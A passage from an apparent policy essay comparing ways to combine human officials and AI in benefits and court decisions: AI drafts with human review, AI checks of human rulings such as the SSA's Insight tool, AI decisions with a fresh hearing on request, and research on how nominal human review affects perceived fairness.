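In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

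Green also argues that human oversight makes bad tools easier to adopt. In a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction in this reasoning, since a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have examined the score instead of relying on judges to correct it.

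Oversight also shifts blame to the people with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose and sold the system were more responsible. If an agency allows a referee ten minutes for a file and the referee signs a bad draft, the referee could be blamed in the same way.

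Green proposes two stages of approval before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and provides evidence that it is reliable and that people can oversee it as planned. The evidence should include experiments with the officials who will use it.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the explanation and can refuse permission.

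The right role for an algorithm depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, and would bar an untrustworthy one from decisions that need a lot. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. Much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores, which a reviewer can barely check against a file. With the help of quotations, the students in the Los Angeles trial caught more than half of the Default Assistant's mistakes, though they also changed some correct recommendations for the worse. Institutions, too, can treat review as a formality, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did with its quality reviews, and they may lack the means to do better. *Evaluation as Due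 Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes agencies that have gone decades without the technical resources to modernize and now face pressure to adopt hasty fixes.

More fundamentally, approving a tool protects claimants only on average. An approval process could have stopped Michigan from averaging wages, but it could not find the one email that decides the warehouse worker's appeal. Green does not want to remove people from decisions altogether, and the proposal is best read as a condition for using AI under any arrangement, including the review of drafts.

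### Letting AI check a person's decision

Much of the problem with reviewing AI drafts is avoided if the referee decides the case and writes the reasons, and the AI then looks for mistakes before the ruling goes out. The referee has to work through the file, and nobody has to stay alert while approving hundreds of correct drafts.

The US Social Security Administration has used software in this way for years. Its Insight tool flags possible errors in disability decisions by the agency's judges. According to an audit by the agency's inspector general (SSA OIG, 2019), analysts on the appeals side use the flags when they recommend whether to uphold, change, reverse or send back a decision. Insight also gives feedback to judges and decision writers in the hearing offices, so it can help before a claimant has to appeal.

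The Insight software checks decisions for departures from policy and internal contradictions. For example, a decision might find that a claimant cannot stand for more than two hours a day and then conclude that he can work as a security guard on patrol. Software can compare the two findings every time, even in a long ruling where a tired judge could miss the conflict. It can also check dates, arithmetic and required steps.

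This kind of check is much weaker when a wrong decision is internally consistent. If the judge disbelieves an honest claimant and writes careful reasons, nothing in the ruling looks odd. To find a missed exhibit, the software has to read the file too, and AI reviewers of medical notes caught only a minority of omissions even when they had the source. If the judge and the AI both misread a document, the check will seem to confirm the mistake.

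Checking can also create errors, because a false alarm may persuade a referee to change a correct decision. In the Spanish experiments with invented criminal cases, people who had judged correctly often changed their judgment after seeing a wrong AI rating. A flag should therefore identify the conflict and the pages involved, without suggesting the opposite outcome.

In an invented example, referees working alone get 80 of 1,000 appeals wrong. The AI then flags half of the wrong rulings and 10% of the 920 correct ones, 132 in all. The referees reopen only the flagged files, so they change few correct rulings to wrong ones. They fix 30 of the 40 flagged rulings that were wrong and get 3 wrong that had been correct, which leaves 53 wrong rulings. At 10 minutes per flag, the check adds 22 hours of work.

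By the time their decisions are checked, the referees have already spent 3,000 hours on the 1,000 appeals, at Nevada's 2024 estimate of three hours each. Reviewing AI drafts would take them about 800 hours, including the time to redo one draft in ten from scratch. Checking the referees' decisions can therefore improve them, but it won't save referees time on a backlog. An agency could recover some of that time by having AI draft the background sections, which seldom decide the case.

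Nobody seems to have published a trial that measures how much Insight changes the accuracy of disability decisions. The agency's inspector general later reported an analysis showing 31% fewer quality flags in one group of decisions. This is encouraging, but writers can learn to avoid flags without deciding cases better. Having flagged and unflagged cases decided again blind would show whether fewer flags mean fewer wrong rulings.

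The flags also create a record of each judge's work. According to the Social Security Administration's *Insight* entry in the federal data catalog, the tool produces previously unavailable data on the content and quality of hearing decisions. The data are useful for finding common errors, but supervisors could also use them to pressure individual judges, so they need the same limits as other test results.

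### Letting AI decide small cases, with a fresh human hearing

If a reviewer adds only a signature, it may be more honest to let the AI decide and give anyone who disagrees a real hearing. People with small claims would get an answer in minutes instead of months, and referees could spend their time on cases where someone contests the AI's decision. Posner and Saran consider this a possible future for low-stakes disputes that turn on mechanical rules, with human judges able to review the results.

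Some companies want to go much further. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) advertise an AI arbitrator that they say already performs as well as human arbitrators. The advertised price is a flat $10,000, compared with the $100,000 they say a dispute costs now. That price is too high for a small claim, and it is four times what the American Arbitration Association charges for its AI Arbitrator, although the two products may handle different disputes.

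The right to a human hearing has to be easy to use. The referee should also decide from the record and testimony, without starting from the AI's ruling. If the referee only checks that ruling for obvious mistakes, the agency has recreated draft review at a later stage, and only for people who complain.

The main weakness of offering a fresh hearing on request is that many people never challenge a wrong decision. Cigna expected few patients to appeal its refusals, and few defendants respond in Los Angeles debt cases. If the AI wrongly refuses 40 of 1,000 small claims, and a quarter of those people request a hearing and win, 10 refusals are corrected and 30 stand. Reviewers who catch 60% of wrong refusals would have corrected 24. A fresh hearing therefore protects people better than review only when the share of wrongly refused people who request one is higher than the share of wrong refusals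 that reviewers catch. Few requests would be needed to do better than symbolic review, but doing better than careful review would be hard.

If a fresh hearing and decision takes 180 minutes and reviewing a draft takes an average of 48, automatic decisions save staff time as long as fewer than about 27% of people ask for a hearing. The true limit is somewhat higher because people also appeal against reviewed rulings.

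An agency could reduce the danger by letting the AI grant claims but sending every proposed refusal to a person. Claimants would no longer have to find the AI's wrongful refusals themselves, though the agency would need to check a sample of the grants for improper payments. This arrangement works less well in disputes between private parties, because granting the subcontractor's $60,000 claim means ordering the builder to pay it. Both sides there need the same easy route to a human hearing.

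### Why public trust is not evidence of quality

People generally consider a human judge fairer than a machine, so an agency that removes its reviewers may lose public trust. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) studied how much human involvement it takes to prevent that loss. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

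*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Hermstrüwer, 2026) summarizes research in which participants rated an algorithm as less fair than a human. Some participants read about a thorough human review of the algorithm's decision and others about a brief one. Adding a human reviewer removed the gap, even when the reviewer gave the case minimal scrutiny.

The reviewer closed the gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Black participants also rated the courts that combined a human and an algorithm as less fair than White participants did, according to Hermstrüwer's summary. An overall average could therefore hide distrust among some of the people a court serves.

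*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern, with participants rating decisions by a human and an AI together much like human ones. Both studies measured reactions to descriptions of decisions. Someone who has just lost their benefits might react differently, especially if they learned that the reviewer spent two minutes on the file.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a faulty process look legitimate. Their results support Green's worry that oversight creates a false sense of security. If a brief review reassures people as much as a thorough one, an agency cannot use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its reviews are thorough. It could cut its review time from 30 minutes to two, let many more wrong rulings through, and see no change in its fairness scores.

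Trust is still worth having, since people are more willing to obey decisions they consider fair. Courts and agencies can earn some of it without a nominal reviewer. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports experiments in which giving people a hearing before an AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges.

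### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares the arrangements as they would probably work in a benefits agency. No study has tested all of them on the same cases. Green's institutional approval has its own row, but an agency could add it to any arrangement that uses AI.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Staff cost | Appeal burden | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides without AI | Those the person notices while working through the file | High: a full decision in every case | Claimants must challenge the person's mistakes | The person who decides |
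| A person reviews an AI draft | Visible mistakes more than omissions, and some good drafts get worse | Low if reviews are short, but short reviews catch less | Claimants must challenge what the reviewer misses | The reviewer signs, but the agency chose the tool and the time limit |
| A person decides and AI checks | Contradictions, slips and skipped steps, but few errors of judgment | Slightly higher than deciding without AI | Probably lower, because some corrections come before the ruling goes out | The person who decides, with the agency answerable for the checker |
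| AI decides, with a fresh hearing on request | Only those that somebody challenges | Lowest if few people ask for a hearing | Highest: claimants must find the AI's mistakes | The agency |
| The institution justifies the tool first | Bad rules and unreliable tools, but not mistakes in a single file | A study before launch and monitoring afterward | Lower if it keeps bad tools out | The agency's leaders |

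Agencies can also combine the arrangements within one case. In the warehouse worker's appeal, software could mark her filing as on time if the date stamp shows it was, and send it to the referee if it appears late. The referee who held the hearing would decide whether she had good cause to quit and write the reasons for that finding. The AI could then draft the procedural history and search the file for documents that contradict the referee's finding. This would take more of the referee's time than signing a full draft, but the AI would never propose a decision on her benefits.
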